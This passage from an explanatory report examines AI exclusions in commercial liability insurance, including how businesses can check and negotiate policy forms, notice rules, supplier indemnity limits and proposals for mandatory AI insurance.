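Injury is the most serious gap. Cyber and E&O insurers usually exclude it because they expect the customer's CGL policy to cover it, which made sense until CGL insurers began to exclude AI. If the bakery's chatbot leaves almonds off a cake label and a customer has an allergic reaction, the CGL insurer can refuse the claim because a chatbot made the error, and the cyber and E&O insurers can refuse it because it involves an injury. The bakery could then have to pay the customer's hospital bills itself, even if it has three policies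 with limits of $1 million each.

Some technology E&O insurers, however, will add limited injury cover, and the professional policies that architects and engineers buy normally do cover injuries from bad designs. The contractor with the undersized beam might have cover if it carried one of these policies. But Leung and colleagues found that specialist insurers had also introduced exclusions for design professionals that target AI-generated specifications, code and drawings. A firm with AI exclusions in both its CGL and professional policies could have no cover for the beam under either.

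A separate AI policy can also leave claims uncovered if they are made after it ends. Testudo's is a claims-made policy, whereas most CGL policies are occurrence policies. Suppose the bakery's customer falls ill in 2027 and sues in 2029. An occurrence policy from 2027 would cover the claim even if the bakery had since changed insurers. A claims-made policy from 2027 would cover it only if the bakery had kept renewing the policy or had paid for extra time to report claims.

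### Why was there no admitted replacement for contractors?

By mid-2026, nobody had identified an admitted insurer that sold contractors a replacement for the cover CG 40 47 removes. The main separate AI policies came from coverholders backed by Lloyd's insurers, which generally sell this kind of cover in the US as surplus lines. Cowbell's policy will also be non-admitted, and only wholesale brokers will sell it, so a contractor's usual broker will have to go through one.

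Surplus lines cover isn't necessarily a bad deal, and Lloyd's insurers are financially strong. But the buyer normally pays an extra state tax and gives up the protections that come with an admitted insurer. The state has reviewed the form an admitted insurer can use to remove the cover, but probably not the policy form the contractor has to use to replace it.

Contractors are also not these sellers' main target customers. Testudo aims at medium and large companies, and Armilla's list of priority industries includes finance, healthcare, retail and telecommunications but not construction. A framing company with ten employees and one chatbot subscription may struggle to get a quote, or may find that the minimum premium is too high for its risk.

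The lack of data helps explain why admitted insurers have been slow to fill the gap. Leung and colleagues found no published record of losses for any of the affirmative AI products they studied. Admitted insurers generally have to file their prices as well as their wording, and many states expect them to show that the prices are reasonable. Surplus lines insurers can start with a rough estimate of the price and change it the following year.

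HSB, a US insurer owned by Munich Re, launched AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026, according to Leung and colleagues. This may be an exception to the lack of admitted cover, but they don't establish whether HSB sells it on an admitted basis, whether contractors qualify, or whether it pays for injuries on a building site. A contractor's broker should ask about it before concluding that no admitted cover exists.

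### How big is the market?

Nobody appears to have published total premiums or the number of policies sold for separate AI cover. Fenwick says affirmative AI products are at an early stage and not yet widely adopted. Most available figures are for the largest policy a company could buy, which CSIS puts at $25 million to $50 million for the specialist products. OpenAI reportedly arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks through Aon, but it is one of the world's largest AI companies.

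AIUC's report, *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argues that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the whole industry cooperates on incident data, standards and monitoring. A $1 billion limit would be 20 times AIUC's current maximum. Some people in the industry think the report's warnings about existing policies are exaggerated and part of a campaign to sell new ones, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*.

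Sellers often point to demand instead. Armilla's website cites the Geneva Association's survey, in which 90% of 600 corporate insurance buyers saw a need for dedicated generative AI cover, though their answers didn't commit them to buying it. Investors have put in some money, but not much. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reported in October that Harbor, a San Francisco startup, had raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block their bad decisions and insure the remaining risk. That sum is less than half of what a single Armilla policy could pay.

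The products on sale don't closely match reported incidents, either. A companion study compared Leung and colleagues' list of threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, in which a system gradually becomes less accurate as the world changes, but the incident records contained no cases of it. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, but only three products covered it. Drift may well cause losses that never become public, since a company has little reason to announce that its software got worse. But insurers seem to have started with the failures they can define and measure, which are not necessarily the ones that cost their customers money.

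## What can a business check and negotiate?

A business that wants to act on the brokers' October warning can start by checking its policy's schedule of forms, which lists the number of every form in the policy. The schedule is usually with the declarations, the opening pages that state the limits and the premium. The ISO numbers to look for are CG 40 47, CG 40 48 and CG 35 08, each followed by the edition date 01 26.

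Insurers' own exclusions can have any form number and almost any title, but searching the whole policy for "artificial intelligence" should find most of them. In *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions*, Jeziorski (2026), who works for the broker Founder Shield, recommends also looking for "algorithmic processes", "autonomous decision-making" and "generative models". Jeziorski reports that some new endorsements exclude "automated content creation", but doesn't name the insurers that use them.

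The business can then compare the schedule with last year's. Suppose both list CG 00 01 04 13, the April 2013 edition of ISO's main CGL form, and this year's adds CG 40 47 01 26. The main form is the same, so the business needs to read only the new page. Big "I" advises agents to compare the two versions of the main form, including the definitions, if its date has changed. Changes to definitions can also narrow AI cover.

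The business should then repeat the check for every umbrella and excess policy. PropertyCasualty360's *Umbrella and excess liability challenges in the era of autonomous tech* (2026) reports disputes over the "follow-form" wording that ties these policies to the ones beneath them. If an excess insurer has added its own AI exclusion, persuading the primary insurer to drop its exclusion won't restore the excess cover.

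Finally, the business needs a list of where it and its suppliers use AI, since an exclusion may apply to both. Gallagher suggests separating tools that support a decision from those that make one or replace technical work. Shumaker suggests also listing AI tools that employees use without permission and AI features inside existing software. A contractor might begin with cost estimating and bid management, the most common uses in a survey Rosanes cites of more than 1,000 industry leaders.

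### What a certificate leaves out

Landlords and project owners often ask for a certificate of insurance instead of the policy. The usual form, the ACORD 25, shows the insurers, policy numbers, dates and limits, but not the exclusions. Its small print says the policy's terms still apply. A contractor's certificate could therefore look the same before and after the insurer adds CG 40 47 to the policy.

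A March 2026 column in Insurance Journal explains that a certificate of insurance has historically shown a policy's coverages and limits, not whether the policy satisfies a contract. The columnist reads the December 2025 edition of the form as letting a broker show a $1 million limit for a $2 million policy if the contract requires only $1 million. A project owner who wants to know about AI exclusions should ask for the schedule of forms and a copy of any AI endorsement.

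### How much warning must an insurer give?

New York has one of the more detailed notice rules. Under section 3426 of its insurance law (published by FindLaw), an insurer that wants to add an exclusion at renewal must write to the business and its broker 60 to 120 days before the policy expires, giving its reasons and describing the change "in plain and concise terms". For most excess policies and very large customers, the minimum is 30 days.

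The effect of a late notice depends on how late it is. Suppose a bakery's CGL policy expires on June 30:

- If the insurer sends the notice on May 20 and the bakery renews, the exclusion still takes effect with the new policy, because the bakery had at least 30 days' warning.
- If the insurer sends it on June 10, the old terms continue until August 9, which is 60 days later.
- If the insurer sends it on July 5, the old terms continue for another year, unless the bakery cancels or buys other cover.

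This protection doesn't last indefinitely. Mondaq's *New York statutory remedy limited to a single policy period* describes a dispute over an exclusion for hedge funds. The policyholders argued that because the insurer had notified only their brokers, it couldn't rely on the exclusion in any later policy until it corrected the mistake. The remedy covered only one policy period. A business that overlooks an improperly added AI exclusion in 2026 may therefore be unable to challenge it on this ground in 2028.

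California's section 678.1, also on FindLaw, has the same notice window of 60 to 120 days when an insurer makes renewal conditional on the "elimination of coverages". If the notice is late, the old terms continue for 60 days. Unlike New York's law, the section doesn't mention added exclusions, so an insurer might argue that CG 40 47 narrows a coverage without eliminating it. The insurer doesn't have to send a separate notice if it offers the changed terms in writing within the window, so a California business may have to find the change in the renewal offer itself.

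New York's rule doesn't apply to surplus lines policies, although surplus lines insurers were among the first to exclude AI. Admitted insurers sometimes make mistakes. Big I New York's *Insurers, Get Your Act Together on Commercial Lines Renewals* describes one that told customers it would add an abuse exclusion partway through their policy terms. An underwriter at another insurer believed that issuing a renewal policy early enough made the notice unnecessary. A business should keep the notice and a record of when it arrived.

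### Rewriting the Haynes Boone clause

Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions Are Here, but Negotiable* (2026) quotes an exclusion from a real policy. The exclusion removes cover for any claim, wrongful act, damages or defence costs "based upon, arising out of, or in any way involving" the insured's actual or alleged use of generative AI. Policyholder Pulse attributes very similar wording to Hamilton.

The term "wrongful act" suggests that the clause comes from a professional or management liability policy, which would have no Coverage B. The table instead uses a hypothetical CGL policy with the same exclusion. It applies each change separately to three earlier examples: the beam that a chatbot made too small, the bakery's libellous flyer, and the beam that an employee sized by hand while a chatbot polished the emails. These results are also predictions.

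| Change to the exclusion | Possible wording | Chatbot's beam error | Chatbot's libel | AI only in the emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "In any way involving" generative AI | No cover | No cover | Doubtful |
| Delete it | None | Cover | Cover | Cover |
| Limit it to Coverage B | Applies only to personal and advertising injury | Cover | No cover | Cover |
| Require a direct cause | Applies only to harm directly caused by an AI error | Doubtful | Probably no cover | Cover |
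| Restore bodily injury | Does not apply to bodily injury | Injuries only | No cover | Injuries covered, property doubtful |
| Restore reviewed or incidental use | Does not apply to output an employee checked, or to routine correspondence | Cover if the contractor can prove the check | Depends on what counts as a check | Cover |

Deleting the exclusion is the best result and needs no drafting. An underwriter may agree if the customer barely uses AI, or if a rival insurer has offered a policy without the exclusion.

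Limiting the exclusion to Coverage B is probably the most realistic change for a small business to request, because ISO already has a form for it, CG 40 48. An underwriter at an admitted insurer may need a new filing to rewrite a sentence for one customer, but can often replace one filed form with another. The disadvantage is that ISO's forms don't limit the exclusion to AI use "by the insured", as the Haynes Boone clause does, so the business should ask for those words if the insurer is free to add them.

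Haynes Boone suggests tightening the causal link by replacing the three linking phrases with "for". The question would then be whether the claim is for negligent use of AI. "For" would help the contractor with the undersized beam more than "directly caused by", because the injured workers are suing over an unsafe beam. Under "directly caused by", the insurer could still point to the chatbot's wrong figure. "Solely caused by" would also help, since the engineer's approval contributed to the collapse.

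Professional firms also benefit if the exclusion requires a closer link between AI and the claim. United Policyholders' *Policyholders Should Negotiate To Limit AI Exclusions At Renewal*, an article by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, gives the example of a firm that uses AI to develop marketing materials and later faces a malpractice claim. If the exclusion applies to anything "in any way connected to" AI, the insurer might refuse the claim because of those materials. The firm should also ask the insurer to delete "or alleged", so that the insurer can't refuse to defend it because of a claimant's unproven allegation about AI.

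If the insurer won't limit the exclusion to Coverage B, a business can ask it to restore coverage for bodily injury instead. Suppose $700,000 of the $850,000 settlement over the beam went to the injured workers and the rest paid for the tenant's stock. The insurer would pay the $700,000 and normally the $120,000 in legal costs, leaving the contractor to pay $150,000. The contractor can point out that insurers often made the same concession when they first excluded data breaches.

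Jones Day recommends asking for an exception for incidental use, and insurers may also become more willing to restore cover for AI output that someone has reviewed. According to Big “I”, presenters from Insuraviews expect some insurers to use blanket exclusions and others to restore cover for AI use that customers disclose and can document for an audit. An exception for reviewed output would need to say who must check it and what record they must keep. The bakery's owner read the flyer and believed it, which might or might not count as a check. The business would have to prove that the exception applies, so an engineer's signed and dated approval could be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

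### Who can get these changes?

Haynes Boone says the result of a negotiation can depend on how well the customer and its broker know the underwriter, how important the customer is to the insurer, and how aggressive the request is. A construction company that pays $400,000 a year in premiums through a large broker can ask for custom wording. A framing company that pays $6,000 probably can't, but it can look for another insurer while insurers are still competing hard for liability business.

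The law firm Shumaker argues that insurers are most likely to adjust wording when it is new. Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, says that insurers responded to Covid-19 and PFAS with broad exclusions and adjusted them over time. Both firms represent policyholders and sell help with negotiating policy wording. A third firm, Haynes Boone, says it helps dozens of clients a year with policy terms, but none of the three reports how often insurers have agreed to change an AI exclusion.

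The list of AI uses gives an underwriter a reason to agree to CG 40 48. A roofer who can show that the company uses a chatbot only for scheduling has a better case than one who doesn't know what AI the estimators use. The roofer should raise the subject well before the insurer's notice is due, because a New York business may otherwise have only two months to negotiate or find another policy.

### Questions about AI on the application

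Insurers are also asking customers about AI. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* describes an application in which Philadelphia Indemnity asks what percentage of a business's revenue comes from AI software or services, and whether the business uses generative AI to produce original content, including advertising. The application gives no meaningful definition of AI or generative AI.

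A wrong answer can leave a business with less cover than an exclusion would. Suppose the bakery's owner answers "no" to the question about content, not knowing that an assistant writes the flyers with a chatbot. A customer then slips on a wet floor. CG 40 47 would not affect that claim, but the insurer might try to rescind the policy, which means cancelling it from the beginning. If it succeeded, the bakery would have no cover for the fall or for anything else under that policy.

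PLUS's *The Insured CANNOT Get the Application Question Wrong* (2025) describes a case in which a federal court in California let an insurer rescind five consecutive employment practices policies because of misrepresentations on renewal applications. The case didn't concern AI, but a business that copies last year's answers about AI could repeat an error in the same way.

The insurer has to show that the wrong answer was material, meaning that the truth would have affected its decision. In California it doesn't have to prove intent to deceive. According to the notes to a standard jury instruction, Justia's *CACI No. 2308. Affirmative Defense*, the fact that the insurer asked a specific question is usually enough to establish that the answer was material. Some other states treat innocent mistakes more leniently.

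A policyholder may still have a defence if the question was unclear, according to Miller Nash's *When the application is the risk of rescission*. An insurer may also lose the right to rescind if it renews the policy after starting to investigate the answers. But answering carefully is cheaper than making these arguments in a lawsuit. Law360 recommends agreeing on a definition of AI with the insurer and attaching it to the application. The business should ask each department what AI it uses, date its answers, and note which suppliers didn't answer its questions about AI. It should also ask the insurer whether it must report new uses during the policy.

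The business shouldn't leave all this to its broker. National Law Review's *Policy Rescission* warns against relying solely on the broker for the application, because an insurer can rescind a California business's policy over even an innocent error.

### Contracts that assume ordinary cover

Most construction contracts don't mention AI, according to Gallagher, and many project owners assume that a standard ISO policy broadly covers injuries and property damage. If the contractor's policy includes the CG 40 47 exclusion, the contract's wording determines whether the contractor is in breach. If the contract only requires a CGL policy on ISO forms, the contractor may have complied, because ISO also wrote the exclusion. The owner then has less protection than it expected. If the contract forbids exclusions that reduce completed operations cover, the contractor is probably in breach from the day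 it signs.

After a breach, the owner might claim the money that the missing insurance would have paid, and a CGL policy generally doesn't cover a broken promise to buy insurance. Businesses already sign contracts that they can't fully satisfy. The Insurance Journal column quotes one requiring insurance for "all indemnity agreements", which are promises to pay another party's losses, but the columnist had never reviewed a policy that fully covered the indemnity agreements in most contracts.

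Hand (2026), in *Policyholder Advocate*, explains that businesses transfer risk through promises to pay another party's losses and through insurance requirements, such as making the owner an "additional insured" under the contractor's policy. An AI exclusion in that policy would normally apply to the owner too. The contractor would still be bound by its promise to pay the owner's losses, so it could owe money that its insurer won't cover.

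The contractor can reduce this risk by showing the owner the endorsement before signing the contract and asking for a written waiver of any requirement the endorsement breaches. It should also ask its subcontractors for their schedules of forms. Otherwise, it may discover after an accident that the steel subcontractor's policy has the same exclusion as its own.

### Is the broker liable for missing the exclusion?

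Big "I" warns agents that failing to notice changes in forms could lead to claims under their own errors and omissions (E&O) policies. It tells them to alert customers to any form that reduces coverage. Discussing a similar problem with cyber insurance, it imagines a client complaining that the agent never offered the coverage.

The professional guidance that Big “I” gives its members doesn't establish that a broker is legally liable for missing an AI exclusion, and no reported decision appears to have held a broker liable for that. In New York and California, a broker must generally try to get the cover that a client requests, but usually has no duty to suggest more. That can change if the broker misinforms the client or takes on a larger advisory role.

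A client can strengthen its position by emailing its broker to ask for a CGL policy without an AI exclusion, and for a warning if the broker can't find one. This gives the broker a definite task, which a general request to renew the insurance does not. If the broker ignores the email and the beam collapses, the contractor has a much better claim against the broker. The contractor would still have to show that another insurer would have sold it the cover, and the broker would probably reply that the contractor could have read its own policy.

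## What happens when an AI loss is uninsured?

A business without insurance for an AI loss pays for it out of its own money. If that money runs out, the people the business harmed don't receive the rest of what they are owed, unless somebody else is also liable.

Suppose CG 40 47 applies to the contractor whose chatbot undersized a steel beam. The contractor spends $120,000 on lawyers, and a court orders it to pay $700,000 to the two injured workers and $150,000 to the tenant. Before the lawsuit, the contractor had $150,000 in the bank, trucks and tools worth $240,000, and customers who owed it $110,000. It owed $150,000 to its suppliers and $160,000 to its bank, with the bank loan secured by the trucks and tools. The owners' stake was worth $190,000.

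| What happens | What remains |
|---|---|
| The contractor adds up everything it has | $500,000 |
| It pays its lawyers $120,000 | $380,000 |
| The bank recovers its $160,000 loan | $220,000 |
| The bankruptcy itself costs $20,000 | $200,000 |

The workers, the tenant and the suppliers are owed $1 million in total, but only $200,000 is left, so each gets 20 cents on the dollar. The workers receive $140,000 of their $700,000 and lose the other $560,000, almost three times what the owners lose. With an ordinary CGL policy, the insurer would have paid them in full and the contractor would still be in business.

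Because the workers were hurt on the job, their employer's workers' compensation insurance should pay their medical bills and part of their lost wages. A passer-by hit by the same floor would not have this cover. The workers could also sue the engineer who approved the beam, or the landlord if it was careless too. The owners' homes are normally safe if the business is a company, but not if it is a sole trader.

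Many injury lawyers work for a share of the compensation, so they may turn down a case against an uninsured firm that can't pay. Others will settle for what the firm has. In some settlements, the firm also gives the injured person its right to sue its insurer, and the injured person agrees not to pursue the firm's assets. The injured person would then have to argue in court that the AI exclusion didn't apply.

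### Will the AI supplier pay?

The contractor's other hope is the company that supplied the chatbot. The standard contracts of three large suppliers offer it very little.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* commit the company to defend and indemnify business customers, but only against claims that their paid use of the service or its output violated someone's intellectual property. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) and Microsoft's terms for its online services include similar commitments. None of the three companies promises in these terms to pay when the output injures someone.

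| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims over output that it will defend | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Bodily injury | Not included | Not included | Not included |
| Cap on most other liability | Customer's fees for the past 12 months | Customer's payments for the past 12 months | Set in the customer's separate licensing agreement |

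If the contractor had paid Anthropic $1,200 in the past year, it could recover at most $1,200 under the cap. The cap applies to negligence and product liability as well as breach of contract, and the customer must take any dispute to arbitration. The terms also make customers responsible for deciding whether output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it, so Anthropic could argue that it owes nothing.

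OpenAI's main business agreement caps its liability. The May 2025 version excluded gross negligence and willful misconduct from the cap, but a wrong floor load in one answer would hardly prove either. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, found that the version dated January 1, 2026 kept the 12-month limit.

The intellectual property promises have no such cap, but they have many exceptions. Anthropic's doesn't cover claims that arise from the customer changing the output or combining it with other companies' technology or content. All three suppliers exclude trademark claims over output used in trade, so the marketing firm that copied a competitor's slogan would get no help. OpenAI lists the output promise for its API and its Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans, but not for ChatGPT Business, which smaller companies use. OpenAI also excludes test versions of its products, and it makes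 customers responsible for what AI agents do on their behalf.

The suppliers' promises do little to replace the coverage that CG 40 47 removes, because they mostly apply to copyright and patent claims, which CGL policies largely excluded already. A larger customer may be able to negotiate better terms, and a specialist software vendor that builds on one of these models may offer its own. But a small contractor will usually have accepted the supplier's standard terms.

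#### The customer may owe the supplier

The vendor's contract can also add to the customer's loss. Microsoft says its online services are not designed for any use in which an error could cause death, serious injury or physical damage. If a customer uses them that way and somebody sues Microsoft over that use, the customer must pay Microsoft's damages and legal fees, even if the plaintiff alleges that Microsoft was negligent. This obligation has no cap. Using the services to size a beam seems to be such a use, because a wrong answer can bring down a floor.

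Anthropic's customers must defend the company against third-party claims "related to" their inputs, again without a cap. If the workers sued Anthropic over the beam, Anthropic might argue that their claim related to the question the employee typed, and the contractor would reply that it was about the answer. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement went further by requiring customers to indemnify OpenAI for claims related to customer content in general.

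The injured workers never accepted any of these terms, so the caps don't bind them. They could sue the supplier directly for negligence or for selling a defective product. Proving fault and causation would be difficult, since a professional engineer checked the chatbot's figure before anyone built from it. If they won, the supplier could easily pay a judgment of this size. It might then try to recover the money from the contractor, which has none left.

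### How do AI developers insure themselves?

AI developers have also had trouble buying enough insurance. OpenAI reportedly has $300 million of cover, but one person familiar with the policy said the real figure was significantly lower, according to a Reuters summary in Insurance Journal of an October 2025 *Financial Times* report. All the report's sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential losses from lawsuits. Aon's Kevin Kalinich said that insurers broadly lacked "enough capacity" for companies that provide models.

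OpenAI therefore considered setting aside investors' money and discussed setting up a captive, an insurance company that a business owns to insure itself. A captive can build up reserves over several years and buy reinsurance. Without reinsurance, though, OpenAI would still pay for its own losses. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* estimated that OpenAI could draw on about $60 billion, 200 times its reported insurance cover.

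Anthropic had to pay part of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement itself because its insurance did not cover the full amount, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), which describes the IPO prospectus the company published in October 2026. The prospectus also disclosed rising directors and officers (D&O) insurance costs and uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover customers' losses without a limit. If many customers face copyright claims over the same model's output, these indemnities could cost the supplier far more than the customers paid for the service.

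Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) reports that Anthropic said its current insurance might not provide "sufficient coverage" for harm on that scale.

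Companies list worst cases in prospectuses partly so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't warned, so Anthropic's warning is poor evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence about the company's insurance, because Anthropic knows what its own policies cover.

In ordinary lawsuits, a lack of insurance matters much less to a developer than to a contractor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, enough for 87 settlements the size of the copyright one, though it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. But an accident that caused $1 trillion of harm would put Anthropic in the contractor's position, and the victims would share whatever money remained.

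### Can insurance make AI safer?

Economists call a firm "judgment-proof" if it can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Steven Shavell's paper *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains why such a firm may take too little care. Its owners can lose only what the firm has, so they have no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount.

Suppose an outside engineer would check the contractor's designs for $5,000 a year, and the check would cut the yearly chance of the $970,000 loss from 2% to 1%. The check would save $9,700 a year on average, so it is worth buying. But the uninsured owners can lose only their $190,000 stake, so the check would save them just $1,900 a year on average, and they would skip it.

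An insurer that covers the whole loss would save the $9,700. It could require the check, or take $7,000 off the premium of any contractor that has it done, and both sides would gain. An insurer that has excluded generative AI saves nothing when a contractor checks its chatbot's work, so it has no financial reason to ask for the check. This is the best argument that exclusions give up a chance to make AI safer.

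The argument depends on the insurer noticing whether the contractor has the check done. If every contractor pays the same premium, an insured owner saves nothing by paying for the check. Suppose the check cost only $1,000. Uninsured owners would buy it, because it saves them $1,900, while insured owners might not bother. Badly priced insurance can be worse for safety than none, although an injured person would still much prefer the contractor to be insured.

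#### Evidence from fuel tanks and cars

Both effects have appeared in other industries. Michigan once had a state fund that paid to clean up leaks from petrol stations' underground tanks. When the fund closed, station owners had to rely on private insurers, which charged more for tanks that were more likely to leak. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011) that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years, as owners closed or replaced their riskiest tanks.

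Car insurance is a less encouraging example. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied US states from 1970 to 1998 in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004). They found that compulsory insurance laws reduced the number of uninsured drivers, but that road deaths rose as more drivers became insured, an increase they attributed to moral hazard.

An insurer can learn a tank's age and material from a form, but it can't so easily observe how carefully someone drives. Whether an engineer really reads a chatbot's calculation is probably hard to observe too. Cyber insurance, the closest comparison to AI insurance, has the disappointing safety record that Schwarcz and Wolff described.

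Nobody seems to have measured whether AI insurance reduces accidents, or whether AI exclusions increase them. Some specialist AI insurers require audits, which is promising, but the effect of those audits isn't known yet. Insurers may also not know what to require, because they have so little data on AI losses. An insurer that can't tell a safe system from a dangerous one can't reward the safe one, and might instead require paperwork that doesn't make systems safer.

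Exclusions could encourage some care. A business that learns it has no cover for AI mistakes may stop using a chatbot for structural calculations, or pay for a second check. This is plausible for a firm that has a lot to lose and can imagine the loss, but much less likely for one that never read its policy endorsements.

### Should the law require AI insurance?

One response to judgment-proof firms is to make insurance compulsory, as nearly every US state does for drivers. For small businesses, such a law would also have to limit exclusions, because a contractor with CG 40 47 on its policy has liability insurance, but the injured workers would still receive 20 cents on the dollar.

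Most scholarly proposals concern developers instead. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout argues that developers of the most advanced models should have to insure against catastrophic accidents and be liable for them up to a limit, even without proof of negligence. Trout predicts that insurers with that much at stake would study the risks, monitor developers and lobby for stricter rules.

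His model is nuclear power insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, US nuclear plants must now carry $500 million of private liability insurance per site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all US reactors share the excess, up to roughly $16 billion in total. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in its competitors' safety. The scheme shows that private insurers will cover part of a potentially enormous risk if the law limits their share. It is much weaker evidence about how to pay for a catastrophe, because the largest accident so far, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers only about $71 million.

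Sharing losses would be harder among AI developers than among nuclear operators. More than 90 reactors contribute to the nuclear scheme, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models. If five of them split a $16 billion bill equally, each would owe $3.2 billion. A fault in widely used software might also affect several of them at once.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort for losses beyond what private insurers can pay, and charge developers a fee based on their risk. Setting that fee would be difficult. With no past catastrophes to count, Trout would have experts estimate the risks, and developers would have an incentive to lobby for a low figure. If the government charged careless and careful developers the same fee, taxpayers would take on the risk without making anyone safer. Michigan's experience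 with fuel tanks is a reason to worry about that.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked causing harm too large to insure or pay for afterwards. If an AI system caused $10 million of damage in a way that could easily have caused $100 billion, the developer would pay for some of that larger risk while it still had the money. This would be difficult because a court would have to estimate how close the accident came to being a disaster, with even less data than an insurer has.
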